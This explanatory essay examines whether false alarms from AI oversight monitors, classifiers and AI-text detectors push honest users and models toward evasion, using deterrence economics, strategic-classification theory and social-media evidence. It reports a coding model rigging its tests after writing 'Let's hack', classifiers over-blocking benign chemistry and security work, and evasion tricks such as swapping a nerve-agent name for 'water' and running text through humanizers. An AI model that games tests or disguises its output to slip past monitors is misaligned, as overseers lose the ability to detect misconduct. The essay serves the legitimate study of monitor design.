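# Do false positives in AI oversight monitors push benign users and models toward evasion?

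## What counts as a false positive, and why can most flags be false?

Companies that run AI systems watch them with automated monitors, which are programs, now often language models themselves, that score a text, a request, a stretch of reasoning or an action for signs of misconduct and flag whatever looks suspect. The system may then refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model, or send the case to a human reviewer. Monitors sometimes flag people and models that have done nothing wrong. These false positives, or false alarms, waste users' time and frustrate them. Someone who is repeatedly flagged for harmless work might also learn to disguise it or take it somewhere the monitor doesn't reach. If enough people did that, the monitor could become less effective at detecting misconduct.

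A content classifier judges text by its subject matter. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced a set of filters for the company's Claude models, illustrates this with rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Such judgments commonly go wrong on translation requests. A person who asks for a translation of an abusive message wants to read the abuse, not produce it. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.5, the model scored low on hateful content, and the company traced this to requests to translate disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations.

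A misuse detector on an AI service checks what users are trying to do with the model, often across a whole conversation. Mike Loukides, who works on a monthly trends column for the publisher O'Reilly, had built a Claude tool that read about a dozen technology news sites each day and wrote a digest. After a couple of months it stopped working, and a message said that the Sonnet 5 model's safeguards had flagged it. When Loukides asked Claude for a diagnosis, Claude pointed to the tool's instructions, which described the site Hacker News with the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting".

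A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), one language model read the reasoning of another whose task was to make a program pass its tests. The coding model sometimes wrote "Let's hack" and then rigged the tests, which made it easy to catch. A false positive would be a flag on a model that mentions a shortcut but doesn't take it. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted misleading hints in exam questions ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A") and looked for flags on models that had kept their original answer. Their over-sensitivity figure for Qwen3-14B was 54.7%. This figure multiplies the share of outputs flagged by the share of answers kept, so it isn't a false positive rate, but it implies that the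 monitor flagged more than half of Qwen3-14B's outputs.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A flag is usually based on a numerical score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), monitors rate each step of an AI agent's work for suspicion from 1 to 10, average several ratings, and raise a flag as soon as the average reaches a threshold that the operator chooses.

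Wherever a monitor sits, it can make two kinds of error. It can flag a benign item, which is a false positive, or fail to flag misconduct, which is a miss. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a rate for each. The miss rate is the share of misconduct that the monitor fails to flag. The false positive rate, which the paper calls the false alarm rate, is the share of benign items that the monitor flags. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of misconduct that the monitor flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate.

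Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the two rates above and on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are misconduct. The false positive rate is a share of benign items, not of flags, so even when it is under one percent, the share of flags that are false can be much higher.

Lowering the threshold flags more misconduct but also more innocent items. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Its two ends are useless because, as Loukides puts it, the only way to be sure of missing nothing is to reject everything, and the only way to avoid all false alarms is to let everything through. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, but getting higher recall at the same false positive rate requires a better monitor.

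*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a strict early prototype of Anthropic's filters, which prioritized robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For an improved version, the researchers searched for the thresholds with the highest recall that kept false positives under fixed limits, including a rise of at most 0.5% on a public set of multi-turn chatbot conversations. They had also retrained the classifiers on more examples of harmless content, so the thresholds don't account for all of the later improvement.

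Yang, Hu and colleagues found the same tension when they compared 22 language models as monitors. Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was moderate (-0.54), and some models did worse than others on both counts. Asking the monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts reduced misses on explicit safety violations but sharply increased false alarms.

### Ten million requests

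Some monitors screen every user request, as Anthropic's classifiers do for its models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Suppose a monitor screens ten million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that it has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.38%, the figures that Sharma and colleagues reported for their improved classifiers.

Of the 100 dangerous requests, the monitor flags 95. Of the 9,999,900 benign ones it flags 0.38%, which is about 38,000. Precision is therefore 95 out of 38,095, or about 0.25%. Roughly one flag in 400 is correct. In general:

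precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Better recall barely helps. A monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of 0.26%. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could afford only one false alarm per 105,000 benign requests, and even the 0.05% refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives for a later generation would mean some 5,000 flags in this example. What matters most is how rare the target is. Here is the same monitor with three different base rates:

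| Share of requests that are misconduct | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (the example) | 95 | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.0466% | 4,427 | 37,982 | 10.4% |
| 50% | 4,750,000 | 19,000 | 99.6% |

The middle row uses OpenAI's estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy. The last row represents a test set like AutoMonitor-Bench, which pairs every bad example with a good one. A monitor can look nearly perfect on such a test set and still overwhelm its operators with false alarms once deployed. Pramod and colleagues make the same point about misuse, which is much rarer in real use than in benchmarks, so they report recall at a capped false positive rate. But their 10% cap would allow up to a million false flags per ten million benign cases.

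The inputs to this example are uncertain. The 100 dangerous requests are an assumption. The 95% comes from synthetic attacks on the whole system, and Claude refused 14% of those even without a classifier. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, and Anthropic found that it was not statistically significant. It approximates the false positive rate only because so little live traffic is dangerous. But even if the false positive rate were ten times lower, more than 97% of the flags would still be false.

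Flags aren't always mostly false. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the chain-of-thought monitor OpenAI used to look for deception had 81% precision and 84% recall, and that deceptive reasoning appeared in 2.1% of one model's responses and 4.8% of another's. If those numbers belong together, the monitor's false positive rate was between 0.4% and 1%, no better than in the worked example. Its flags were mostly right because deception was thousands of times more common than the dangerous requests in the example.

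### Who gets the false flags

False-positive rates can differ widely between groups, which an average doesn't show. The same improved classifiers, which look for chemical-weapons content, flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret technical material, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. Claude by itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry queries from ordinary chatbot users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

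That 3.4% is about nine times the average increase. If each chemistry query carries an independent 3.4% risk of being blocked, someone who asks twenty has about a 50% chance of at least one block, compared with 7% at the average rate.

False positive rates also vary for monitors that check reasoning. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested several monitors on chains of reasoning that contained no mistakes. One of them, a model built to grade reasoning step by step, wrongly flagged 3.63% of the chains in one dataset and 41.09% in another.

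### Blocks that the developer meant to make

Many complaints about false positives concern requests that were blocked on purpose. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It prohibits ransomware and similar work outright. It also blocks what it calls high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points), though it acknowledges that security professionals do this every day. It blocks a large fraction of low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a "safety margin", accepting that it will stop probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The fourth category includes debugging, patching and reading security news, which the classifiers are supposed to allow.

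A false positive is a flag on something outside what the monitor is meant to catch. Loukides encountered one. When a classifier blocks a penetration tester doing honest work, that is not a false positive, because the classifier did what its designers wanted. The tester's objection is to the policy, and a more accurate classifier would still block the request. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifiers to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message says, so a flag on two children's secret alphabet would be correct.

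Sometimes nobody can tell whether a flag is false. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company cut off users whose activity looked close to weapons work, without knowing whether they were trying to make a pathogen. Any measured false positive rate depends on someone's labels, and in cases like this the label is a guess.

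### What a flagged user can do

An honest user who runs into a flag has five options, and the first is to give up the task.

The user can also add true context, such as what the request is for, or appeal by asking the operator to correct the decision or lift the block. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, security professionals can apply for access to dual-use work and should hear back within two business days. Helton, a blocked researcher in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, got approval a few days after registering. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms can't use this route, and Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

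Evasion means changing how an act looks to the monitor without changing the act. In a public contest to break Anthropic's filters, some participants replaced the name of the nerve agent Soman with "water". A benign user, such as a toxicology student doing coursework, could use the same trick.

The last option is exit, which means moving the same activity somewhere the monitor doesn't cover. Loukides found that his tool still ran on Haiku, a smaller Claude model, and that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 could run a very similar one. Developers sometimes recommend a mild form of exit. For an earlier model, Anthropic advised programmers to resend blocked requests automatically to that model's predecessor, which at least keeps the traffic inside the company.

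A model in training has fewer ways to respond to a false flag than a user does. It can't appeal or switch to a competitor, and any selection among its possible responses happens through training, which rewards some outputs over others.

Whether an edit counts as context or evasion depends on whether it gives the monitor a more or less accurate picture of the act. Claude suggested rewriting Loukides's tool with more neutral descriptions like "security industry news", and he made the edits himself. They changed how the tool appeared to the monitor but not what it did, which fits the literal definition of evasion. But the old description of Hacker News, which Claude had written, was wrong, so an accurate replacement gives the monitor a better basis for its score. If the old wording had been accurate and he had replaced it with something vaguer to get past the filter, the edit would have been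 evasion.

By that test, stating one's real purpose is never evasion, even when the only motive is to get unblocked. Anthropic holds that context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorization, separates legitimate security work from harmful work. A penetration tester who writes "the owner of this server has hired me to test it" is supplying the fact that the decision should depend on. A criminal can type the same sentence, which makes it weak evidence and is a reason to verify identities, but an honest tester who writes it is still not evading.

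The claim that false positives undermine monitoring therefore depends on three conditions. First, monitors have to flag benign actors often enough for them to notice. The arithmetic makes this easy to believe for a chemist, but much less so for the average user. Second, those actors have to respond by evading the monitor or leaving. If they mostly give up, explain themselves or appeal, the harm is real but different. Third, the evasion or exit has to make the monitor worse at telling misconduct from everything else. This doesn't necessarily happen, since a harmless user who leaves also takes away a source of false alarms.

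## Why would someone with nothing to hide avoid a monitor?

A wrongful flag costs an honest user something, and dodging the monitor may cost less. Let f be the chance that the monitor flags a harmless request as the user would naturally write it, and f′ the chance that it flags the same request in disguise. Let L be the loss from a flag and k the cost of the disguise, both in minutes. A user who writes naturally loses f × L on average. A user who disguises the request pays k for certain and still loses f′ × L on average. Disguise is therefore cheaper when

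(f − f′) × L > k

Suppose two users each lose 30 minutes whenever a monitor flags one of their requests, and either can spend one minute rewriting a request so that the monitor never flags it. The monitor flags 2% of the first user's requests, so that user loses an average of 0.6 minutes per request by writing naturally, which is less than the minute rewriting takes. It flags 40% of the second user's requests, for an average loss of 12 minutes per request, so rewriting saves that user a net 11 minutes. Rewriting saves time on average when the flag rate is above one in thirty, or about 3.3%.

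Most users are probably well below that. At Sharma and colleagues' average of 0.38%, the expected loss is about seven seconds per request. It rises to about one minute, almost exactly break-even, at their 3.4% for ordinary chemistry queries, and to nearly eight minutes at their 26% for very hard science questions. If lost time drives evasion, it should be concentrated among people whose everyday work resembles what the monitor is meant to detect.

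The one-minute figure may be too high for frequent users, because they can reuse a disguise. If a user spends 20 minutes finding a wording that works and can then reuse it with no further effort, the disguise makes up for that time after 34 requests, even at a 2% flag rate. The size of the loss matters just as much. If 2% of requests lead to account closure, someone who would need 40 hours to recover from it faces an expected loss of 48 minutes per request. Users also act on the flag rate they believe in, which can be far from the real one after a single bad week.

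Evasion also has to save time compared with the honest alternatives. Suppose the second user can spend half a minute explaining what the request is for. If the explanation cuts the chance of a flag from 40% to 1%, it takes 0.8 minutes on average (half a minute of typing plus 1% of the 30 minutes lost to a flag), which is less than the disguise takes. If it only cuts the chance to 5%, the average rises to two minutes and the disguise is quicker. So the same user may explain or evade depending on how much a true explanation lowers the chance of a flag.

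The same inequality applies to a user who leaves for another tool. In that case, f′ is the flag rate at the other tool, and k is the time lost to switching and to dealing with any worse answers. The inequality also applies to a model in training if losses are measured in reward instead of minutes.

### When obeying the rule stops paying

Economists have long studied a related question, which is whether someone obeys a rule at all when the authorities sometimes punish the wrong people. Suppose that breaking the rule brings a gain g. The authorities punish violators with probability t, and by mistake they punish compliers with probability f, which in this formula is a chance of punishment. The penalty is S. A violator can expect g − t × S and a complier can expect −f × S, so complying is the better choice when

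g < (t − f) × S

Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, use a $50 fine to show how punishing innocent people weakens deterrence. If courts convict half of all offenders, the expected fine for a crime is $25, which deters everyone who would gain less than that. If courts also convict one innocent person in ten, the expected fine for staying honest is $5, so the law deters only those who would gain less than $20. They credit the result to the economist Ivan Png, who showed in 1986 that raising the chance of punishing an innocent person by one percentage point weakens deterrence exactly as much as lowering the chance of punishing an offender by one point.

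The evasion inequality is a special case of this formula in which the disguise is the violation. An honest user gains nothing from the disguise and loses k by using it, so g equals −k. The chance of a flag with the disguise, f′, replaces t, and L replaces S. The condition for complying becomes k > (f − f′) × L, which is the evasion inequality reversed. In ordinary law enforcement, t is larger than f, so a heavier penalty deters violations. With an over-sensitive monitor, natural wording can be riskier than disguised wording, and a heavier penalty then makes disguise more attractive. If the first user's loss from a flag doubled to an hour, the expected loss would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 minutes, and the one-minute disguise would become worthwhile.

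Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found a similar limit on penalties for real offenders. Because offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught, the best fine isn't necessarily the highest possible one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complained that the theory of law enforcement models the state's efforts at detection but largely ignores what violators do to escape it. Both works concern people who have something to hide. The formula extends to people who don't, but that alone isn't evidence that they behave this way.

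Innocent people can also respond to wrongful punishment by avoiding the activity. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) report in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, saw social value in reducing such errors partly because errors discourage people from taking part in useful activities. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, calls this the chilling of benign conduct and treats it as a side effect of deterring harm. In the example above, the second user expects to lose 12 minutes on every naturally worded request. If the answer is worth only ten minutes and the user is unwilling to disguise the question, the sensible choice is not to ask. To the operator, this looks much like exit, since the requests stop in both cases.

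### Mistakes about the act and mistakes about the person

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that Png's result covers only one kind of error. With speeding fines, a mistake about the act occurs when a faulty radar gun records a legal speed as an illegal one. A mistake about identity occurs when an officer misreads a license plate and fines the wrong driver. Driving slowly does not protect anyone from the second kind. Let t be the chance of being fined for one's own speeding, m the chance of being fined for someone else's, and S the fine. A speeder then faces an expected penalty of (t + m) × S, and a law-abiding driver faces m × S. The difference is t × S, which does not depend on m, so mistakes about identity do not change deterrence.

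Most false positives in AI monitoring are mistakes about what a user or model did, rather than who did it. Loukides, for example, wasn't being blamed for another user's attack. Png's result therefore applies to most content classifiers and misuse detectors, and to monitors that read a model's reasoning.

Lando's objection applies when the operator punishes one person for what another did. This can happen when colleagues share an account, a thief uses stolen login details, or a company blocks everyone on a network because of one abuser. Rewording a request doesn't reduce this risk, so f and f′ are equal and the user has no reason to disguise anything. The user may still have a reason to leave or open a separate account, because either step breaks the link with the real offender.

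Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that mistakes about identity do weaken deterrence, because whenever someone is convicted of another person's crime, the guilty person goes free. In their example, a 10% chance of such a conviction lowers the chance of rightful conviction from 50% to 40%, and the law again deters only people who would gain less than $20. Lando had anticipated a similar argument and thought the effect was small. Even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten offenses, and 30% of those convictions kept the police from finding the real offender, eliminating all wrongful convictions would raise an offender's chance of punishment by only about three percentage points.

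The reply seems even weaker for automated monitors, because a classifier that flags the wrong account can still flag the right one a minute later. The reply would matter more where human investigators follow up flags one at a time. Mungan (2017) wrote in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* that economists still had no consensus on how wrongful convictions affect deterrence.

Lando also questioned the assumption that people either comply or violate. A driver can choose any speed, and one who distrusts the radar gun can drive well below the limit to be safe. Drawing on earlier models, Lando concluded that moderate measurement error usually makes people over-comply. Very large error can make them under-comply, because slowing down then barely changes the measured speed.

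AI users can also over-comply instead of evading. A toxicology student, for example, can leave out the question about doses. That isn't evasion, because the request itself has changed, and it makes the answer less useful without making the monitor less effective. Whether users over-comply or evade probably depends on what affects the monitor's score. If the score mostly depends on vocabulary, a nervous user can ask the same question in different words, but if it depends on the substance of the request, the user has to ask for less.

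### A theft game with wrongful fines

These theories are hard to test outside a laboratory because nobody knows how many innocent people the courts convict. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore ran an experiment in which they set the error rates themselves. They recruited 192 undergraduates in Milan, gave each a sum of money, usually €10, and let each decide whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves who failed the check that followed kept the money but paid a €10 fine, and in some conditions honest players could be fined the same amount by mistake. Everyone knew the probabilities before choosing.

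In the first study, 48 students played every condition. In the second, 144 different students made a single choice each. These are the results for players who started with €10:

| Chance that a thief pays the fine | Chance that an honest player pays the fine | Stole, first study | Stole, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 29.2% | not run |
| 50% | 0% | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| 100% | 50% | 86.5% | 91.7% |
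| 75% | 25% | 77.1% | not run |

In the top row, stealing brings no advantage because the fine cancels the gain. In each of the other three rows, stealing earns €5 more than honesty on average, so Png's formula implies similar amounts of theft across them. The first study's results were close to that prediction. Theft nearly tripled when honest people had a 50% chance of being fined, even though every thief was still fined.

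In the second study, wrongful fines led to clearly more theft than missed thieves did (91.7% of players stole, against 75.0%). Rizzolli and Stanca attributed the gap to how much players valued the money. An honest player who is wrongly fined drops from €10 to nothing, while a thief who escapes rises from €10 to €20, and most people care more about their first €10 than their second. The gap closed when the researchers changed the starting sums to even this out. When half the thieves escaped and players started with nothing, 94.4% stole, close to the 91.7% under wrongful fines. When half the honest players were fined and players started with €20, 77.8% stole, close to the 75.0% under missed thieves.

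This is good evidence that false positives can make people less willing to follow a rule, but it is weaker evidence about monitors. The lowest nonzero error rate was 25%, which few users of a real classifier will ever face. The players also could only steal or abstain, with no way to hide, so the experiment couldn't show whether someone facing wrongful fines would rather pay to look innocent.

### Paying to look honest

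Computer scientists study that choice under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury designs a classifier. The Contestant sees it and may then alter the input, at a cost, to get a more favorable verdict. The Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for the original input.

The paper gives an efficient method for learning a classifier whose error is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible when the cost function belongs to a natural class called separable. Roughly, a cost is separable when it splits into one part that depends on where the Contestant starts and another that depends on where the Contestant ends up. For general costs, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has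 found one. In both cases the Jury is judged only on accuracy, and the costs that honest contestants bear to pass don't count against it.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, adds up that spending. It defines social burden as the average, over people who deserve a positive decision, of the cheapest change that would get them one:

social burden = E[ lowest cost of reaching an accepted input | the person deserves acceptance ]

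The paper proves a trade-off between this burden and the institution's own interests. For example, suppose a service scores how legitimate each request looks and accepts everything that scores 6 or more. Half of its honest users score 6 and the other half 8, so all of them pass. Cheats score 4, but each minute spent rewriting a request adds a point, and they will spend up to three minutes, which takes them to 7. To keep them out, the service raises its bar to 8. Honest users who score 6 must now spend two minutes rewriting to get in, only because cheats can fake a 7. The social burden rises from zero to an average of one minute per honest user.

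The theorem is about how much effort it takes to look honest, and it doesn't establish how many people make that effort. Milli and colleagues chose this measure partly because it doesn't require people to respond optimally, which they consider a strong assumption in practice. The measure also treats all changes alike, so two minutes spent uploading proof of employment count the same as two minutes spent on a misleading paraphrase, though only the paraphrase is evasion.

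*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) defines social cost as the share of good users who adapt. In its baseline model, harsh institutions reject both users who fake and good users who haven't inflated their features. A good user facing such an institution has to adapt or accept rejection, which is roughly the position of the user with the 40% flag rate.

The burden is unlikely to fall evenly. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that any fixed cutoff treats similar people differently, because someone just short of it has to work for a decision that a nearly identical person gets without effort. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) adds that when error rates differ between groups, the burden probably does too, and that equalizing the rates doesn't guarantee a small gap in burden.

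The group that evades a monitor less can therefore be the one that loses more time to it. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of harmless requests from both chemists and historians, and each flag delays the user by 30 minutes. The expected delay is three minutes per request for both groups. If disguising a request takes a historian one minute and a chemist ten, historians will evade and lose one minute per request, while chemists will put up with the flags and lose an average of three.

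An operator can try to make disguise riskier by auditing. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds audit risk to these models. In the evasion inequality, an audit that catches a disguise with probability a and carries a penalty P replaces k with k + a × P. For the user with the 40% flag rate, who gains 11 minutes from each disguise, a 10% chance of being caught would need a penalty of at least 110 minutes to cancel the gain. But audits can also be wrong, and punishing honest wording would encourage more evasion.

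### Cost or resentment

People may also avoid a monitor because they think it has treated them unfairly. According to research on procedural fairness, which owes much to the psychologist Tom Tyler, people follow rules largely because they see the authority behind them as legitimate. They judge legitimacy by how the authority treats them, for instance whether it hears their side and explains its decisions. On this view, a false flag can make the monitor seem less legitimate as well as waste the user's time.

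Rizzolli and Stanca describe one way this could work. A rule stops being a useful guide to behavior when the authorities punish someone for following it, but stays intact when a violator escapes. The theft game was partly a test for this extra effect, and no such effect appeared once the players had the same amount at stake. That is fairly weak evidence against the fairness explanation, because players learned their outcomes only at the end, so nobody made a choice while angry about a fine they had just received.

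Players in the same experiment cared about more than money. In the condition where half the thieves escaped, a thief could never end up with less than an honest player, yet a quarter of the players in the second study still refused to steal. Presumably, some users will likewise keep writing honest requests even when evasion would save them time.

The two explanations differ on who evades and for how long. If people evade to avoid the inconvenience of false flags, evasion should be rare among those with low flag rates, even just after a false flag, and should fade once users notice that the monitor has improved. If they evade out of resentment, one insulting flag could be enough to change the behavior of someone with a 2% flag rate, and the change could continue after the monitor is fixed. The resentment might also spread to unrelated rules.

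Offering a quick appeal should reduce evasion under both accounts, because it gives people a hearing and also shrinks L, so it wouldn't tell the two apart. A better test would be to tell users exactly which phrase set off the monitor. That makes it easier to find wording that gets past it, so evasion should rise if people only weigh the effort of evading against L, but fall if they mainly want an explanation.

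Both could operate at once, since k includes any discomfort a user feels about misleading the operator. Suppose rewriting takes someone one minute, and they count the discomfort as equal to two more. If a flag loses them 30 minutes, they start to evade at a flag rate of 10%. If an unjust flag removes the discomfort, the break-even rate falls to 3.3%, about the rate the chemists already face.

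## What do writers do when filters wrongly flag them?

Social media platforms were removing posts automatically long before AI companies screened requests. Schools and publishers began using detectors of AI-written text after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Ordinary people have had time to adapt to both kinds of classifier, and some have told researchers and reporters how they did it.

### Coded words on TikTok

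Software removes more than 100 million TikTok videos a quarter, according to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024). Many creators try to avoid removal by using algospeak, which is evasion regardless of motive. They misspell or replace words they think the filter flags, such as writing "seggs" for "sex".

In the summer of 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they used coded terms. The researchers had searched the app for 70 such terms and written to 198 people whose videos contained one. The 19 creators had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and covered subjects from sex education to comedy. One said that TikTok had taken down a diagram of a vulva. Another, who made educational videos about sexual assault, lost a video that contained the word "harassment" and one that mentioned Nazis. A third lost a video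 after saying "lesbian".

Several of them described having content removed and then turning to coded words. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* reports a similar account from a sex educator named Plumb. TikTok flagged or took down "countless videos" of hers on innocent topics, so she switched to coded words. Other creators picked up the habit from videos they had watched. Coded words often made the videos worse. Fifteen sex educators interviewed separately also mentioned avoiding certain terms altogether, which is closer to the over-compliance that Lando described among drivers.

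These creators evaded moderation partly because of removals they considered wrong. We can't tell from the interviews how typical they are, because the researchers only approached creators who already used coded words, and fewer than one in ten of those gave an interview. The sample therefore excluded anyone who lost a video and posted the next one in plain English.

### What creators believe about the filter

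The 19 creators mostly worked out the rules by trial and error, and their theories differed. One creator talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others felt they had to discuss the topic in code. Outsiders can't easily check who was right. A researcher interviewed for the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) said there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation practices.

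Ungless and colleagues surveyed a broader sample of 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. Of these, 12.8% said TikTok had removed something of theirs, and 14.1% believed it had suppressed their posts by limiting who saw them. Neither figure is a false positive rate. A third of those who reported removals said the removed posts included material some people might find offensive, which the rules may well forbid. Suppression is even harder to establish, because users often infer it from low view counts, which uninteresting videos also get.

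Respondents' beliefs about censorship didn't closely match their own experience of it. Nonbinary respondents were more convinced than men that TikTok censors posts about social justice, yet they weren't significantly more likely to post such content or to report losing it. Bisexual respondents showed a similar gap between belief and experience on erotic content, and the researchers suggested that this group's belief came from other people's reports or from wider experience of prejudice. If coded spelling depends on beliefs like these, it could remain common even after a platform reduces its moderation errors.

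Some of the suspicions had a basis. Ungless and colleagues cite leaked documents, published by the German site Netzpolitik, showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people. TikTok was hiding harmless videos, as those users suspected, but not because of a faulty filter.

About 3% of survey respondents had stopped using TikTok, and only one of them gave too much moderation or censorship as a reason. But the researchers screened participants for TikTok use, so they probably missed many people who had quit.

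### Who loses posts

In the same survey, 22.2% of bisexual respondents reported a removal, compared with 11.5% of straight respondents and 4.5% of gay respondents. So did 28.6% of people of mixed or multiple ethnicity (six out of 21), compared with 12.3% of white people. Some of these groups were very small. The result for disabled users is more reliable, because they reported more removals even after the researchers accounted for how often they posted about controversial subjects. Trans respondents were no more likely than others to report a removal, though there were only 20 of them.

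Users' reports of removals don't show which removals were wrongful. Ungless and colleagues describe an earlier survey of users on several platforms, by Haimson and colleagues (2021), that tried to make this distinction. Black, trans and conservative users all reported high levels of removal. Black and trans users mostly described losing posts about their own lives that followed the rules, while conservative users had typically lost posts that broke rules on hate speech or misinformation. All three groups may have felt mistreated, and all three had a motive to disguise their next post, but only the Black and trans users were reacting mainly to false positives.

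A University of Illinois researcher's team found that TikTok users of all backgrounds changed their language to avoid suppression. Those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalized groups.

### When a chatbot made essays look more human

Early detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged essays by non-native English speakers far more often than essays by American students. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by people for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

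The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Many detectors treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. The researchers tested this by asking ChatGPT to enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.77%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the flag rate rose to 56.65%.

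Liang and colleagues warned that honest non-native writers might need AI tools to keep detectors from flagging their writing as AI-generated. Where a school bans such tools, this would be worse than ordinary evasion, because a student who had been following the rule would now be breaking it, and the detector would be less likely to flag the work.

The samples were small, and the results cover only the detectors of 2023, most of which relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

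### Error rates in 2026

The leading commercial detectors now rarely flag text that people wrote unaided. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They used nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program, each with about five essays. Almost nobody could have used a chatbot for the applications from 2020 to 2022, so any flags on those are almost certainly false. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of those applicants and Pangram 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test, the kind of writers whom detectors wrongly flagged in 2023.

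These low rates depend on where the user sets the threshold. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "mixed" or "human", and Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence "AI" labels. When they also counted "mixed" and less confident labels, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Turnitin, another detector company, told NPR (2025) that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing.

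GPTZero's false positive rate of 0.8% per applicant is roughly 0.16% per essay if its errors are spread evenly. Northern Illinois University estimates that first-year students in the United States write 22.35 million essays, so even this lower rate would produce about 36,000 false flags.

Free detectors can be much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service before ChatGPT came out, and found false positive rates from 0.0% to 100.0%. After human editors improved the English, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while MAGE's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. A writer who doesn't know which detector a teacher uses therefore can't know whether better prose will make a false flag more or less likely.

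Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 detector, which is still available, on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference was statistically significant but small, and some of the posts may have been AI-written.

Writers who use AI for light editing face a much greater risk. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015 and had an AI model rewrite them in three ways, from polishing the abstract to composing a new one from the article. They then put the results through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords text so that detectors take it for human writing. The detectors flagged these shares:

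| Version of the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Someone who writes unaided has almost nothing to gain from a humanizer, at least with these two detectors. Someone who has had a chatbot polish the wording can use one to cut the risk of being flagged from between 38% and 64% to a few percent, so the evasion inequality predicts that they will be strongly tempted to do so. Whether that person is benign depends on the school's rules. If the school forbids AI editing, the flag is correct. If the school allows it but the teacher treats every flag as cheating, the flag is a false positive, and Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing then carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their editing prompt also asked for more than grammar fixes,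 so students who only correct their grammar may face less risk than the table shows.

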